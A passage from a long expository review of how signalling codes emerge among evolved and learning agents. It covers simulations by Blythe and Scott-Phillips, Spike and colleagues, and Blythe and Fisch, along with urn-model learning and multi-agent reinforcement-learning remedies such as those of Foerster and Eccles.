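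In the first experiment, Blythe and Scott-Phillips compared two head starts, with 500 runs of 1,000 generations for each. In one, the agents already moved towards lights but never switched on their own lights, and in the other, they already lit up when on food but never moved. Both head starts were large, with three of the four numbers already at their maximum. Communication emerged more often when the agents already lit up.

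Part of the difference came from unreliable lights. If no agent uses its light, contrast can drift without any effect, so when lights later come on they may not indicate food. When the researchers fixed contrast at its maximum, communication became more likely among agents that already followed lights. Fixing directionality made no detectable difference among agents that already lit up. Even with these values fixed, lighting up was still a better starting point for communication than following lights.

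Blythe and Scott-Phillips suspected that the rest of the difference came from how useful each missing half of the code was by itself. An agent that moves finds more food even if nobody signals, whereas using a light doesn't benefit an agent until another follows it. In the second experiment, they therefore gave agents extra food for using their lights, matched to what agents would find by wandering. Both head starts then worked about as well as the better one had before. A code is thus more likely to start if the missing half is useful for another reason.

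The two routes match two that biologists have described in animals. Ritualization starts with the sender's behaviour, as when animals that urinated on leaving their territory came to mark its boundary that way. Sensory manipulation starts with the receiver's behaviour. Quinn gives the example of male water mites, which vibrate their legs in courtship. The females respond because they already use vibrations to find prey. An earlier mathematical model by Scott-Phillips, Blythe and others suggests that the possibility of deception favours ritualization, because the sender must already gain something from its act for the act to exist, but the receiver need not gain anything from a reaction that others exploit.

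### Signals that develop within a lifetime

These simulated agents all evolved and did not learn during their lives, but a similar change may happen through learning in apes. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes Plooij's observations of chimpanzee mothers, who lift an infant's arm to groom underneath it. By six and a half months, an infant may raise its arm to make room, and at eleven months one raised its arm to start the grooming. In this account, the partner first learns to respond before an act is complete, and the actor then learns that it can stop early and still get the response.

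Graham, Rossano and Moore (2024), in *The origin of great ape gestural forms*, report evidence that bonobo infants develop some gestures from useful behaviour. However, they reject this as a general explanation, along with the opposing view that apes inherit their gestures. They propose that apes deliberately show familiar movements and body parts, which others can understand without any shared history because their bodies are similar. This would make the first signal easier to establish, but only for agents that can recognise an unfinished action.

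Simulated agents can also learn to use each other's movements. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, used reinforcement learning to train three pursuers to catch a faster evader. The pursuers had no message channel, and each learned separately. Without help they never caught the evader, so they never earned the reward for a catch. The training therefore started them at 1.2 times the evader's speed, had them chase it in a straight line at first, and gradually slowed them down. The pursuers learned to catch an evader moving twice as fast as they did. Pursuers that had the same training but could not see each other settled into fixed roles and failed when they moved at 0.8 times the evader's speed.

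Grupen and colleagues also measured how much a pursuer's move reveals about a teammate's next move. If a and b are the two moves, the information in bits is

I = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of moves. It is zero if the moves are independent. The trained pursuers reached up to 0.375 bits per time step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other strategies. To get a sense of the difference, suppose that each pursuer goes left or right equally often. A teammate that copies the previous move 72 per cent of the time gives about 0.15 bits, and one that copies it 84 per cent of the time gives about 0.375.

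The measure can mislead. Pursuers that ignored each other also scored slightly higher at low speeds, because chasing the same evader made their moves look coordinated. Pursuers that could not see each other failed, which is better evidence that watching teammates helped. But Grupen and colleagues call any information in an agent's position an implicit signal, even if the agent did not move there to influence its teammates. Under the stricter definition, they showed that agents can learn to use cues, but did not test whether those cues became signals.

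Dylan Cope and Peter McBurney came closer to this second step in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*. In their account, the receiver learns to respond to something in the environment, and the sender then learns to imitate it. Suppose a door creaks when it is on the left, and the sender can make the same sound but does so at random. If half the creaks come from the door, a receiver that steps left when it hears a creak is right with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Once the receiver does this, the sender has a reason to creak when the door is on the left.

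The ready-made response matters because agents with a weak code may earn less than agents with no code. Cope and McBurney consider a sender that can earn a reward u by doing something other than signalling, and a receiver that earns 1 for choosing the right one of n equally likely acts. A pair that never signals earns u + 1/n on average. A partial code beats this only if the receiver responds correctly to signals with probability greater than u + 1/n. With four acts and u = 0.3, the receiver must be right more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

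Cope and McBurney tested the idea on a parallel task, in which two agents had to stand on the same square as an item to collect it. The items sometimes gave off signals, and an agent could tell which direction a signal came from but not what had made it. In the evolutionary version, imitation helped, but only three of ten runs succeeded in each condition. For reinforcement learning, they used a larger grid and ten runs per condition, with these results:

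| Overlap between the agents' signals and the items' signals | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All signals | 8.51 | 0.91 |
| One signal | 11.90 | 1.26 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 |

Agents that shared all their signals with the items improved earliest but finished with the lowest average reward, probably because they could not tell a partner from an item. With one shared signal, the agents imitated the items more often just as their scores began to rise, and less often once their scores levelled off. This suggests that a signal borrowed from the items helps agents start a code but later hinders them. The agents were trained centrally, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that learn separately.

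*Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing* (2025) uses a related design for reinforcement-learning agents. The agents first learn how to act on images of their world. Senders then make images that receivers interpret with the same learned policy, so the response exists before the signal, as in sensory manipulation.

The main lesson from evolution also applies to these learners, since one half of a code gives the other something to adapt to. The second experiment on lights may matter even more to them. A learner soon gives up an act that earns less reward than its alternatives, so a cue is most likely to last long enough for a partner to learn it if the act is useful anyway, like bending the knees before a lift. Quinn's robots had the advantage of coming to share the same network, so they could all play both roles, whereas two separate learners have to acquire matching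 roles from their own experience.

### Whether a signal can leave its movement behind

Critics can object that such signals remain tied to the movements they grew from. Bending the knees can show a partner when to lift, but it is hard to see how it could come to mean "wipe the left half first". Arranz and colleagues note that the robots' dance refers to nothing beyond the robots themselves, and Nolfi grants that such models have produced only simple forms of communication. Marocco and Nolfi (2006), in *Origins of Communication in Evolving Robots*, also found that their robots' signals were based on behaviour the robots had acquired earlier.

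Biologists reply that a signal can become independent of the behaviour it grew out of, a process they call emancipation. *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays* describes how movements used for walking or breathing can become displays that different situations trigger. A signal's form can also change. Graham and colleagues note that, if apes do ritualize their gestures, some may no longer resemble the original action. Ordinary movements can in principle carry any message, as *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) shows by encoding messages in an agent's actions. But this requires an encoder and a matching decoder, so it doesn't explain how two agents would first agree on a code.

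The best evidence against the objection comes from an evolutionary simulation in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023). A sender and a receiver start in a nest on a circular track with five feeding sites, one of which has food. Only the sender can detect the food, and only while the sender is at that site. The sender can give off a signal of any strength, which the receiver can detect only while both are in the nest. Their score depends on how long the receiver spends at the food near the end of a trial. Pairs that could not communicate scored at most 0.2, while pairs able to communicate reached about 0.47.

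None of the forty populations used the strength of the signal. Most receivers instead relied on when the sender came back to the nest, and about half the populations relied on how long it stayed. A sender that found food nearby came back sooner, so its return time was a cue to where the food was. On average, scores rose above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after return times began to vary with the location of the food. The score counted only where the receiver went, so selection could preserve a sender's timing only for its effect on the receiver, and the sender's movement had therefore become a signal about the location of food the receiver could not see.

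The same experiment supports the objection in another way. When Bernard and colleagues made the senders move at a fixed speed in one direction, so that their timing revealed nothing, all forty populations evolved to use signal strength. This took 42 times as many generations but led to a higher final score, 0.51 compared with 0.47. Yet no population that started with timing switched to strength, probably because, as in Skyrms's team games, an agent that changes its code on its own does worse.

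## Can observation start a code without reward?

A movement starts to become a signal when a partner watches it and learns to respond. Some researchers argue that watching alone is enough, with no reward and no earlier use for the signal. Their critics reply that observation can pass on and sharpen a code but cannot start one. The critics give several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Learning from noise

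The simplest objection is that agents can't observe a code that doesn't exist yet. If they all signal at random, a newcomer sees only random signals.

But a small sample of random behaviour is usually uneven. In some simulations by Spike and colleagues, each newcomer learns from 35 exchanges covering five meanings, or about seven per meaning. Seven uses cannot divide evenly among five signals, so the newcomer sees some signals more often than others and has something to learn from.

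Whether observation can start a code without reward depends on the learning rule. If newcomers only copy, chance eventually fixes one of the five signals for each meaning. The probability that all five meanings then have different signals is 5!/5⁵, or 3.8 per cent. On average, only 3.4 signals are in use, and a receiver that knows the code perfectly is right 67 per cent of the time. The obverter rule makes meanings less likely to share a signal, because an agent that follows it prefers the signals that others are most likely to interpret correctly. Noise and a bias against ambiguity can therefore produce a code together, and the simplest objection applies only to plain copiers.

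Blythe and Scott-Phillips point out in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* that most models fix in advance the channel, the roles of sender and receiver, or the forms that signals can take. Such models can show how one code turns into another, but not how communication starts. In simulations of observational learning, the program makes a sender produce a signal in every exchange, so the sender is already signalling even when its signals are random.

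Their food-seeking agents never developed a code in 500 runs when they started with their lights off and did not move. Observers would do no better from that start, because an agent that copies a silent population stays silent, and a bias can't sharpen differences that no agent produces.

Agents with bodies usually make noise, though. They grunt under a load and splash when they drop a cloth into a bucket. If these sounds vary even slightly with the situation, an obverter can learn from them as it would from random calls. It then makes a sound because it expects others to understand it, which turns the cue into a signal. Observation can start a code this way, but only from sounds or movements that agents already make for other reasons.

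### Knowing what a signal is about

An observer also has to know what each signal refers to, but if it does, the signal seems to add nothing. In *Joint Attention and Language Evolution*, Kwisthout, Vogt and colleagues (2007) concede that earlier simulations, some of them Vogt's own, had this problem because the speaker transmitted its meaning along with the word. They asked how much agents could learn if they shared only a focus of attention.

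Their ten agents talk about objects with three features each, such as a colour, a shape and a size. Each feature has four possible values, so there are twelve meanings. In every exchange, both agents see four objects, and the speaker says a word for one feature of one object. As in Smith's simulation, the hearer counts how often the word occurs with each feature it could still mean.

Kwisthout and colleagues then added two kinds of help. In *checking*, both agents look at the object the speaker has chosen, which leaves the hearer with three features to consider. In *following*, the speaker says the word and then turns to a second object that has the named feature, and the hearer keeps only the features the two objects share. For example, if the speaker says "bim" about a large red cube and then looks at a small red ball, only "red" is left.

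| Shared attention | Average features left to learn from | Success rate | Average exchanges until success was perfect (limit 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 25% | Not reached |
| Following only | 4.6 | 70% | 97,471 |
| Checking only | 3 | 92% | 66,147 |
| Checking and following | 2.1 | 100% | 2,403 |

Some of the gain from checking comes from the gaze rather than the words, since a hearer that guesses among three features is right a third of the time anyway. Following also gives the hearer a lot of help, because a speaker that picks out a second example with the right feature is close to being a teacher, even if the hearer only follows its gaze. Still, the hearers in these four conditions received no reward or correction, and their partners never gave them a meaning directly. A third kind of help, in which the hearer points to another object and the speaker confirms or rejects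 it, is feedback, but it added little once the agents had the other two.

Shared attention also weakens the objection that the signal is redundant, because a signal may be redundant while the hearer is learning it and still be useful later. Suppose one agent carries plates and another wipes the table. At first they work side by side, and the carrier hears a call each time the table is clean. The call is redundant then, because both agents can see the table. Later, when the carrier is waiting in the kitchen and cannot see the table, it can learn from the same call that the table is clean.

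In physical tasks, an agent often sees the situation shortly after it receives a signal about it. The partner in the kitchen can walk in after a call and see whether the table is clean, and the agent that carries the table backwards sees the door as it goes through. Each can then match the signal to its meaning without a reward. But an agent that never sees the situation can't learn the meaning by observation. Spike and colleagues conclude that agents that received only signals could never agree on what the signals meant.

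Oliphant also placed the difficulty in working out what another agent means. According to *The Importance of Rapid Cultural Convergence*, Oliphant held that people can read one another's intentions, and that once this capacity exists, a learned code reliably follows. On this account, much of the explanation lies in a capacity that exists before the first word, rather than in learning.

### Why anyone should signal

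A shared reward gives a learner a reason to signal, but observation does not. Defenders of observation can answer that learning from reward is also difficult, because the monkey in Oliphant's example may not survive its first wrong response to a leopard call, and harmless failures often teach the learner little. With five meanings and no code, a reward learner finds out what a signal meant in only a fifth of its exchanges, while an observer finds out in all of them.

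Blythe and Fisch add that some rewards are redundant in the same way as pointing. If a monkey responds wrongly to an alarm call and a leopard attacks, the attack corrects the monkey at least as forcefully as pointing would. Their objection to feedback therefore also applies to learning from such failures.

These replies show that observation can be the safer and faster way to learn, but they don't explain why agents would be motivated to signal. That motive could come from elsewhere, as in Oliphant's evolutionary simulations, where agents that met the same partners repeatedly evolved to send useful signals. Agents with such a motive could still learn how to signal by observation, but observation alone doesn't explain why there were any signals to observe.

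### Rival models in one framework

Arguments like these are hard to settle by comparing published simulations, which differ in group size, number of signals, form of memory and much else. Spike and colleagues therefore rebuilt four of the best-known models in a single framework, an extension of the urn model. Each ball, or token, pairs one meaning with one signal, and an agent draws from the same tokens to send signals and to interpret them.

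Each population had ten agents, five meanings and five signals, and each version of a model ran 10,000 times. Spike and colleagues started with the basic form of each kind of learning and added mechanisms from the original models, at first one at a time. They counted a model as reliable only if every run ended in an unambiguous code shared by all the agents.

| What the agents learn from | Result with nothing added | What made the model reliable |
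|---|---|---|
| Reward for success | No perfect code in any run | A limit of 35 tokens, replacement of old agents by newcomers, or deletion of the hearer's token after a failure |
| Seeing the intended meaning after each exchange | Not reliable | Deletion of tokens that give the same signal another meaning, and of rival signals too if the speaker also learns |
| Observation | No perfect code in any run | Deletion of tokens that give the same signal another meaning |
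| Observation with the obverter rule | Not reliable | A limit of 35 tokens or replacement of old agents by newcomers |

No kind of learning was reliable on its own, but each became reliable with at least one addition. Deleting only rival signals for the same meaning did not make the observers reliable, because it does not prevent pooling, in which one signal stands for several meanings.

Learning by observation and learning by correction turned out to be almost the same model. Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2013), in *Learning, Feedback and Information in Self-Organizing Communication Systems*, found that observers and agents that received corrections took the same time to agree, as long as only the hearer learned. In both cases the hearer ends every exchange with a signal and its intended meaning, and the order in which they arrive makes no difference. Reward learners took significantly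 longer because they learned the intended meaning only when they succeeded. The hearer's pointing in Steels's naming game, which shows the speaker how the hearer understood the word, was mostly unnecessary.

From these results, Spike and colleagues derive three requirements for a reliable code.

The agents need a way to create and pass on referential information, which links signals to meanings. They don't need to receive it every time, since agents that learn from reward receive it only after a success.

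They also need a bias against ambiguity. Observers get it from deletion. Under reward, it arises because a signal that stands for two meanings fails more often and so gains fewer tokens. The obverter rule already includes it.

Finally, the agents must lose some information. At first, everyone's tokens come from confused exchanges. If an agent has 1,000 tokens for a meaning, one more changes any signal's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the early confusion persists. An agent that can hold only 35 tokens in total has about seven for each meaning, and a new one can change a share by more than ten percentage points. Forgetting, deleting rivals and replacing old agents with newcomers all let the group escape a poor start.

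The comparison is strong evidence that observation can produce a code, since observers with the right bias did so in every run, and faster than agents that learned from reward. It doesn't show whether observation could lead silent agents to start signalling, because all the agents shared five meanings and five signals from the start, and one of them had to speak in each exchange. Spike and colleagues also note that reward learning lets the environment establish which meaning goes with a signal, whereas observational models assume that the learner can see this. Reward learning therefore requires the least of the learner, though it is slower.

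### Larger groups

Observation can produce a shared code in large populations if learners can see what a signal means, although Hutchins and Hazlehurst's simulated agents agreed more slowly in a larger group. When Spike and colleagues doubled the population step by step from 10 to 1,280 agents, the number of exchanges needed for agreement roughly doubled each time, so each agent took part in about as many as before. The number of meanings had a larger effect. Each time the meanings and signals doubled together, from 5 up to 160, agreement took about four times as long. These estimates rest on only ten runs for each size. Agents that could talk only to their neighbours on a grid usually settled on several local codes.

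Agents that must infer meanings from context find it much harder to agree on words in larger groups. Vogt and Coumans tested agents that saw five possible meanings in each exchange, out of a hundred, and never found out which one the speaker had in mind. After 50,000 exchanges, two agents understood each other 98.5 per cent of the time and chose the same word for a meaning 83 per cent of the time. Agreement on words fell to 11 per cent with six agents and 2 per cent with twenty. The twenty agents still understood 62.7 per cent of what they heard, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among the five meanings. Each agent had in effect built its own vocabulary, and the others had learned to understand parts of it.

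Agents in the larger groups each had fewer exchanges, which explains some of the loss in understanding but not the lack of a common vocabulary, because agreement on words stopped improving early in each run. Agreement improved when experienced agents spoke only to newcomers and then left, reaching about 85 per cent in a population of ten after ten generations. The speakers kept to their preferred words, so learners heard a few words more consistently and passed them on. In a population of twenty, agreement was still low but rising quickly when the simulation stopped.

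### Differences between agents

Blythe and Fisch consider what such learners can do without feedback. They describe the evidence on statistical learning, which relies on how often signals and meanings occur together, as mixed. Children use it well to learn a language that adults already speak. People in experiments also make random word lists more systematic as they pass them on, without feedback on their errors. Simulations reproduce this effect in very small societies but not in larger ones. Even a pair of agents tends to arrive at a poor code, which assigns each meaning a signal at random and leaves some signals unused.

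Their model explains the poor code. If both agents know the topic before anyone speaks, the signals for one meaning never compete with the signals for another, and the code is left to chance, as it is with the plain copier. Some uncertainty about the topic therefore helps, because the agents then have to interpret the signal, which makes the meanings compete for signals.

In each exchange in the model, the signaller and the receiver each begin with expectations about the topic. The signaller picks a topic according to its expectations and a signal according to its memories. The receiver uses the rules of probability to combine its own expectations and memories and choose an interpretation. It assumes that it was right and stores the signal under that meaning. Its older memories for that meaning then fade by a fraction λ.

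Four quantities determine whether a code can arise:

- *certainty* (C), how much the expectations vary from one exchange to the next, from 0 if they never vary to 1 if only one topic is ever in question
- *alignment* (A), how closely the signaller's and the receiver's expectations match before the signal, with 1 for a perfect match
- *variation* (V), how much agents differ in their habits, from 0 to 1
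- λα, the forgetting rate multiplied by α, which sets how much random variation in signals the agents expect

In a large society where everyone can meet, a code grows from a state with no code if

λα < C(1 − V)[A − (1 − V)/(1 + V)]

If all agents had the same habits, V would be 0 and the term in square brackets would be A − 1, which is never positive. In the model, a code can therefore start only if agents' habits differ.

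A case with two agents shows why. Suppose one agent uses signal A for a meaning 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, so the average is 60 per cent. Without feedback, each drifts towards the average. Each agent's shift is proportional to its distance from the average multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is its own frequency of using A. For the heavy user this product is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, and for the light user 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. The light user therefore moves up by more than the heavy user moves down, and the average rises. If the average had been below a half, it would have fallen. A signal that happens to be in the majority for a meaning becomes more common as the agents become more alike, and random encounters keep producing new differences between them.

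The formula shows how much alignment this takes. With λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the values in one set of their simulations, and a very large number of meanings, a certainty of 0.05 requires an alignment of about 0.81, while a certainty of 0.01 requires only about 0.40. Less certain expectations lead to more mistaken interpretations, which make the agents' habits more different and so strengthen the effect. But below a certainty of about 0.002, even perfect alignment is not enough.

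Blythe and Fisch found that learners who are told whether they succeeded reliably start a code only if the number of meanings is below 1/(λα), which is 2,000 for the same values. With more meanings, nearly every early attempt fails, and the few chance successes fade before they can build up. Learning without feedback has no such limit. This comparison is less damaging to Steels's agents than it may seem, because the feedback in this model only distinguishes success from failure, as a reward does, and doesn't show the intended meaning, as pointing does.

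Simulations agreed well with the formula. In one set, the agents had 11 signals for 55 meanings, which limited them to 20 per cent success, compared with 1.8 per cent by guessing. Blythe and Fisch counted a code as established when the agents had gained more than half of the possible improvement over guessing, or about 11 per cent success. Their result is the best evidence so far that a large group can build a code without reward, correction or certain knowledge of what others mean. It may also explain Vogt and Coumans's failures. Even where having no code is a stable state, a small group can reach a code by chance, but a large group cannot, because its fluctuations average out.

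Blythe and Fisch attribute the alignment to shared intentionality, the human ability to share goals and attention, which they think can exist before communication does. But alignment is low where a signal would be most useful. When two agents carry a table to a door that only one of them can see, the other's expectations do not depend on the door's position. Alignment is then zero, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, and the agents cannot build a code in this way. Alignment is higher in the kitchen, because the partner there knows that a table is more likely to be clean the longer the wiping has lasted.

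### Which code

Observation can therefore produce a code, provided that agents already produce varied signals, have some access to what those signals are about, and learn with a bias against ambiguity. It does not explain why the agents signal, or why they end up with one code rather than another.

Suppose the agent at the table has two calls to describe four equally likely situations. The table is clean or dirty, and the cloth is red or blue. A code can divide the situations evenly between the calls in three ways. The calls can distinguish clean from dirty, or they can distinguish red from blue. In the third code, one call covers a clean table with a red cloth and a dirty table with a blue cloth, and the other call covers the other two situations. A listener that has to name the exact situation is right half the time with each code. Blythe and Fisch likewise find that when all meanings are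 equally common, any way of dividing them among the signals works equally well, as long as every signal stays in use.

Only the first code helps the partner with the plates. The other two leave the partner as uncertain about the table as before. Agents that learn by watching each other have no reason to prefer the useful code, and would reach it one time in three if all three were equally likely. A shared reward for setting the table gives agents a reason to prefer it, because only that code raises the reward.

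Observation might still lead to the useful code if both agents already pay more attention to the table than to the cloth. In Blythe and Fisch's model, agents talk about what they expect to matter. But the task would then explain both the agents' interest in the table and their word for "clean".

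## Can reward find a code without help?

A shared reward can favour a useful code over a useless one only if the agents first find some code, and critics of the reward view doubt that they will. They argue that, at first, a receiver does best to ignore random calls, and a sender whose calls are ignored has no reason to make them informative. Game theorists call this state babbling.

Random calls are never perfectly even, and a slight lean gives the receiver something to learn from. This is how urn learners develop a code when two situations are equally likely. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a slight lean is not enough in some other tasks. Suppose the door is on the left 70 per cent of the time. Without calls, the receiver should always step left. If the sender makes the high call for 55 per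 cent of left doors and the low call for 55 per cent of right doors, the door is still on the left after a low call with probability 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.165), or about 0.66, so the receiver should keep stepping left. The calls become worth using only when the sender gets more than 70 per cent of them right, and until then it earns no extra reward for being more accurate.

To keep agents exploring, engineers often add a bonus for unpredictable choices, as *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) does for both moves and messages. This can make the trap worse, because the bonus pushes the sender back towards random calls.

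Exploration is also less effective when two agents have to explore together. If each agent tries something new in 5 per cent of rounds, both do so at once in only 0.25 per cent. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem.

### When talking has a cost

A penalty for communicating makes escape even harder. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, a 2006 paper by Lőrincz and colleagues, shows why with a two-state game. In each round, agent A is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. A can say X, say Y or stay silent, and speaking carries a penalty of c. Agent B can listen, at a penalty of its own, and then guesses A's state. Both gain 1 for a right guess and lose 1 for a wrong one.

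Let α be the probability that A speaks and β the probability that B listens. When A speaks, it says X with probability p₁ in state 1 and p₂ in state 2. When B listens, it guesses state 1 with probability q₁ after X and q₂ after Y. A's average reward is then

αβ(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) − αc

The first term in the paper has an extra factor of 2 that doesn't follow from rewards of 1 and −1. In a finished code, both differences are 1, and A earns 1 − c by speaking to a partner who always listens.

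In the simulations, α and β started at 0.75 and the other four probabilities at random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Each of the two differences was therefore at most 0.2, and speaking could earn A at most 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03 before any penalty for speaking. If that penalty is 0.1, speaking lowers A's reward from every possible start, so A learns to speak less. B learns to listen less for the same reason. The pressure on A to separate X from Y is proportional to αβ, so it weakens as α and β fall. By the time a code might have emerged by chance, the agents have learned that communicating lowers their reward.

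Lőrincz and colleagues conclude that agents need a model of each other's intentions, which in practice means access to each other's rewards as well as habits. An agent with this access can work out its best reply to its partner's current behaviour. It can also reason a step further, choosing the code it wants and counting on the partner to adapt. In the simulations, agents that learned only from their own rewards agreed less often as the cost rose. Agents that modelled each other could agree even when the cost was high, except that pairs in which both reasoned the extra step succeeded only about half the time. This is probably because two codes work equally well, and agents that each choose one and wait for the other to follow will choose the same one half the time.

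The title overstates the results. An ordinary reward learner also reached a code, though slowly, once it had access to its partner's reward. A pair could also succeed if one agent kept its habits fixed, because the other then had a stable code to learn. The paper shows that private penalties and simultaneous learning can prevent a code from forming, but not that agents need a model of another mind to develop one.

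### Codes that stop halfway

Agents that get past babbling can still settle on a poor code. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, by Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, proves this for urn learners with any number of equally likely situations. The codes they can end up with divide the situations and signals into groups, each with only one situation or only one signal. In a partial pooling code, for example, situations 1 and 2 may share signal A while situation 3 has both B and C.

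If there are as many signals as situations, the success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of situations. With three of each, there are six signalling systems, which always succeed, and nine partially pooled codes, which succeed two-thirds of the time. The paper proves that the agents have some chance of settling on each of these fifteen codes, but it doesn't give the probabilities.

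Rare situations are the most likely to end up without a signal of their own, because the agents gain little by separating them from common ones. If a situation comes up once in a hundred rounds, the agents lose at most 1 per cent of the reward by using the same signal for it and a common situation. Earlier researchers reduced this pooling by making agents forget, or by removing balls after a failure, but these methods often depended on well-chosen settings.

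*Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025) proposes a rule that reverses what the urns and balls stand for. The sender has one urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for situations. It goes through the urns in a fixed order, drawing a ball from each. If the ball matches the situation, it sends that urn's signal; otherwise it moves to the next urn. If no ball matches, it stays silent. The receiver does the same with one urn for each act, filled with balls that stand for signals. After a success, each agent adds a matching ball to the urn it used.

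This makes situations compete for signals. In the usual version, the urns for situations 1 and 2 can both fill with A balls, because neither urn affects the other. In Shearer's version, signal A has one urn, which holds balls for both situations. If nine in ten of those balls stand for situation 1, the sender will use A in situation 2 at most one time in ten, and will otherwise try another signal.

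Shearer reports a proof that the rule reaches a signalling system with probability 1 for any number of situations, however unequal their frequencies. The printed appendix works through the case of two situations, assuming that the proportions in the urns settle at 0 or 1. Shearer states there that the general case takes the same argument with many more terms. The simulation results are consistent with this. In one set with five situations, the rarest occurring in 1.3 per cent of rounds, 99.1 per cent of 10,000 runs had a success rate above 99.9 per cent after ten million rounds.

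The rule uses no information beyond success and failure, but it assumes that the options have a fixed order and that agents can stay silent. It also builds in the bias against ambiguity that Spike and colleagues found in every reliable learner, and that bias may explain much of why the rule works. In other simulations, Shearer's agents often reached a signalling system without any reward, as long as they had similar expectations about which meanings would come up.

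### Remedies for neural networks

A computer can easily simulate ten million rounds of a five-situation game, but in a task with movement, memory and many possible messages, agents can't try everything. Foerster and colleagues showed the difficulty in 2016 with a riddle about prisoners. Each day, a warden takes one prisoner at random to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and can switch it. The prisoner can also announce that everyone has now visited the room, which earns the group 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. The bulb is their only way to send messages, and as in a serial task, one of them has to know when the others have had their turn. With four prisoners and ten days, each agent has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies.

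The researchers compared two ways of learning to communicate, testing each with a separate network for each agent and with one network shared by all agents. In reinforced inter-agent learning, agents learn which messages to send from reward, just as they learn which moves to make. In differentiable inter-agent learning, the sender passes a continuous number to the receiver during training, and the receiver's error is passed back through that number to correct the sender's network. After training, the agents round each message to a bit. Adding noise to the channel during training was essential because it pushes the numbers towards extremes, so rounding changes them little.

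With three prisoners, all four versions found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. After the second day, the bulb showed whether one or two prisoners had visited. With four prisoners, agents that had separate networks and learned their messages from reward did no better than agents with no bulb. In another game, each agent had to use a series of one-bit messages to identify a handwritten digit that only its partner could see. Agents that learned their messages from reward failed to learn this game, while agents that shared a network and passed gradients through the channel found an optimal code.

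A smaller game shows why the gradient helps. The sender sees a bit s₁. The receiver sees a bit s₂ and chooses an act a, also 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if s₁ + s₂ + a is even and −1 if it is odd. Until a code exists, either message earns the sender 0 on average, so its rewards don't favor either one. The gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the corrections from good and bad outcomes don't cancel out.

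This remedy needs access to the partner's network, which is possible in a simulator but not for two separate robots or animals. Sharing a network is also a strong assumption, since each agent then communicates with a copy of itself.

Eccles and colleagues returned to separate learners in 2019 and gave each half of the code a push of its own. A sender earns a bonus for positive signalling, which they measure by the information its messages m carry about its experience x:

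I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

Here H(m) is how unpredictable the messages are overall, and H(m | x) is how unpredictable they remain once the experience is known. As in the door game, random calls carry 0 bits and a full code for two equally likely situations carries 1. Maximising this quantity directly worked badly, so the researchers set a target for H(m | x) and left the sender some randomness so that it could move gradually from one code to another. A receiver earns a bonus for positive listening, which means acting differently than it would have without the messages.

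They tested the bonuses on two tasks. In the first, the receiver had to name the sum of two digits, one of which only the sender could see. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for it. Each result comes from 50 runs.

| What the agents learned from | Digit sums: runs with useful messages | Treasure Hunt: runs with useful messages | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
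|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Task reward and signalling bonus | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Task reward and listening bonus | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Task reward and both bonuses | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The order of events in the digit task supports their explanation. The receiver's possible gain from using the messages rose before the sender's with the signalling bonus, and after it with the listening bonus. Either agent's half of the code was enough for the other agent to learn from. Rewarding the sender for influencing the receiver didn't help in the digit task, probably because a sender can have a large influence by always sending the same message.

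Neither bonus depends on whether a message is useful. A sender would earn as much for reporting the colour of its cloth as for reporting a clean table, so the task reward still has to determine what the messages are about. Often it only partly succeeded. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the sender reported on just the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that the bonuses "do not completely solve" joint exploration.

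In *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, Unger and Bruni (2020) argued that standard reinforcement learning is enough without such aids if the incentives are right. They used a grid world in which the sender sees the whole grid, while the receiver sees only its own cell and the one in front. Only the receiver knows which object it has to reach. With a message at every step, the receiver reached its goal almost as quickly as one that could see everything the sender saw. The benefit shrank as messages became less frequent.

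Unger and Bruni reward the sender according to the receiver's own estimate of how well it will do after reading the message, rather than with the usual task reward. If that estimate is 0.8 after one message and 0.5 after another, the sender learns which was more useful long before the receiver reaches the object. They write that the sender has an implicit model of the other agent, which is close to what Lőrincz and colleagues had said was needed. Unger and Bruni also point out that many learning programs already estimate how well they will do. The sender still needs access to the receiver's estimate.

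A year later, Lin, Huh and colleagues at MIT and Facebook trained messages without task reward. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), each agent learns to compress what it sees into a short message from which it can reconstruct its own view. It broadcasts that message, and the other agents learn by reward how to act on it. Hutchins and Hazlehurst's moon agents also had to reproduce a picture from a word, but Lin's agents don't copy each other's words and may use different ones for the same thing.

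In one serial task, two agents in a ten-by-ten grid, each seeing only the cells around it, must open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door first ends the episode with no reward. In the other tasks, two agents must identify each other's pictures, and three agents must find a goal as fast as they can.

| How the agents learned their messages | Red door, then blue: average reward | Pictures: average reward | Steps for all three to reach the goal |
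|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.123 | 0.082 | 169.0 |
| Task reward | 0.174 | 0.099 | 184.8 |
| Task reward and the bonuses of Eccles and colleagues | 0.729 | 0.142 | 158.0 |
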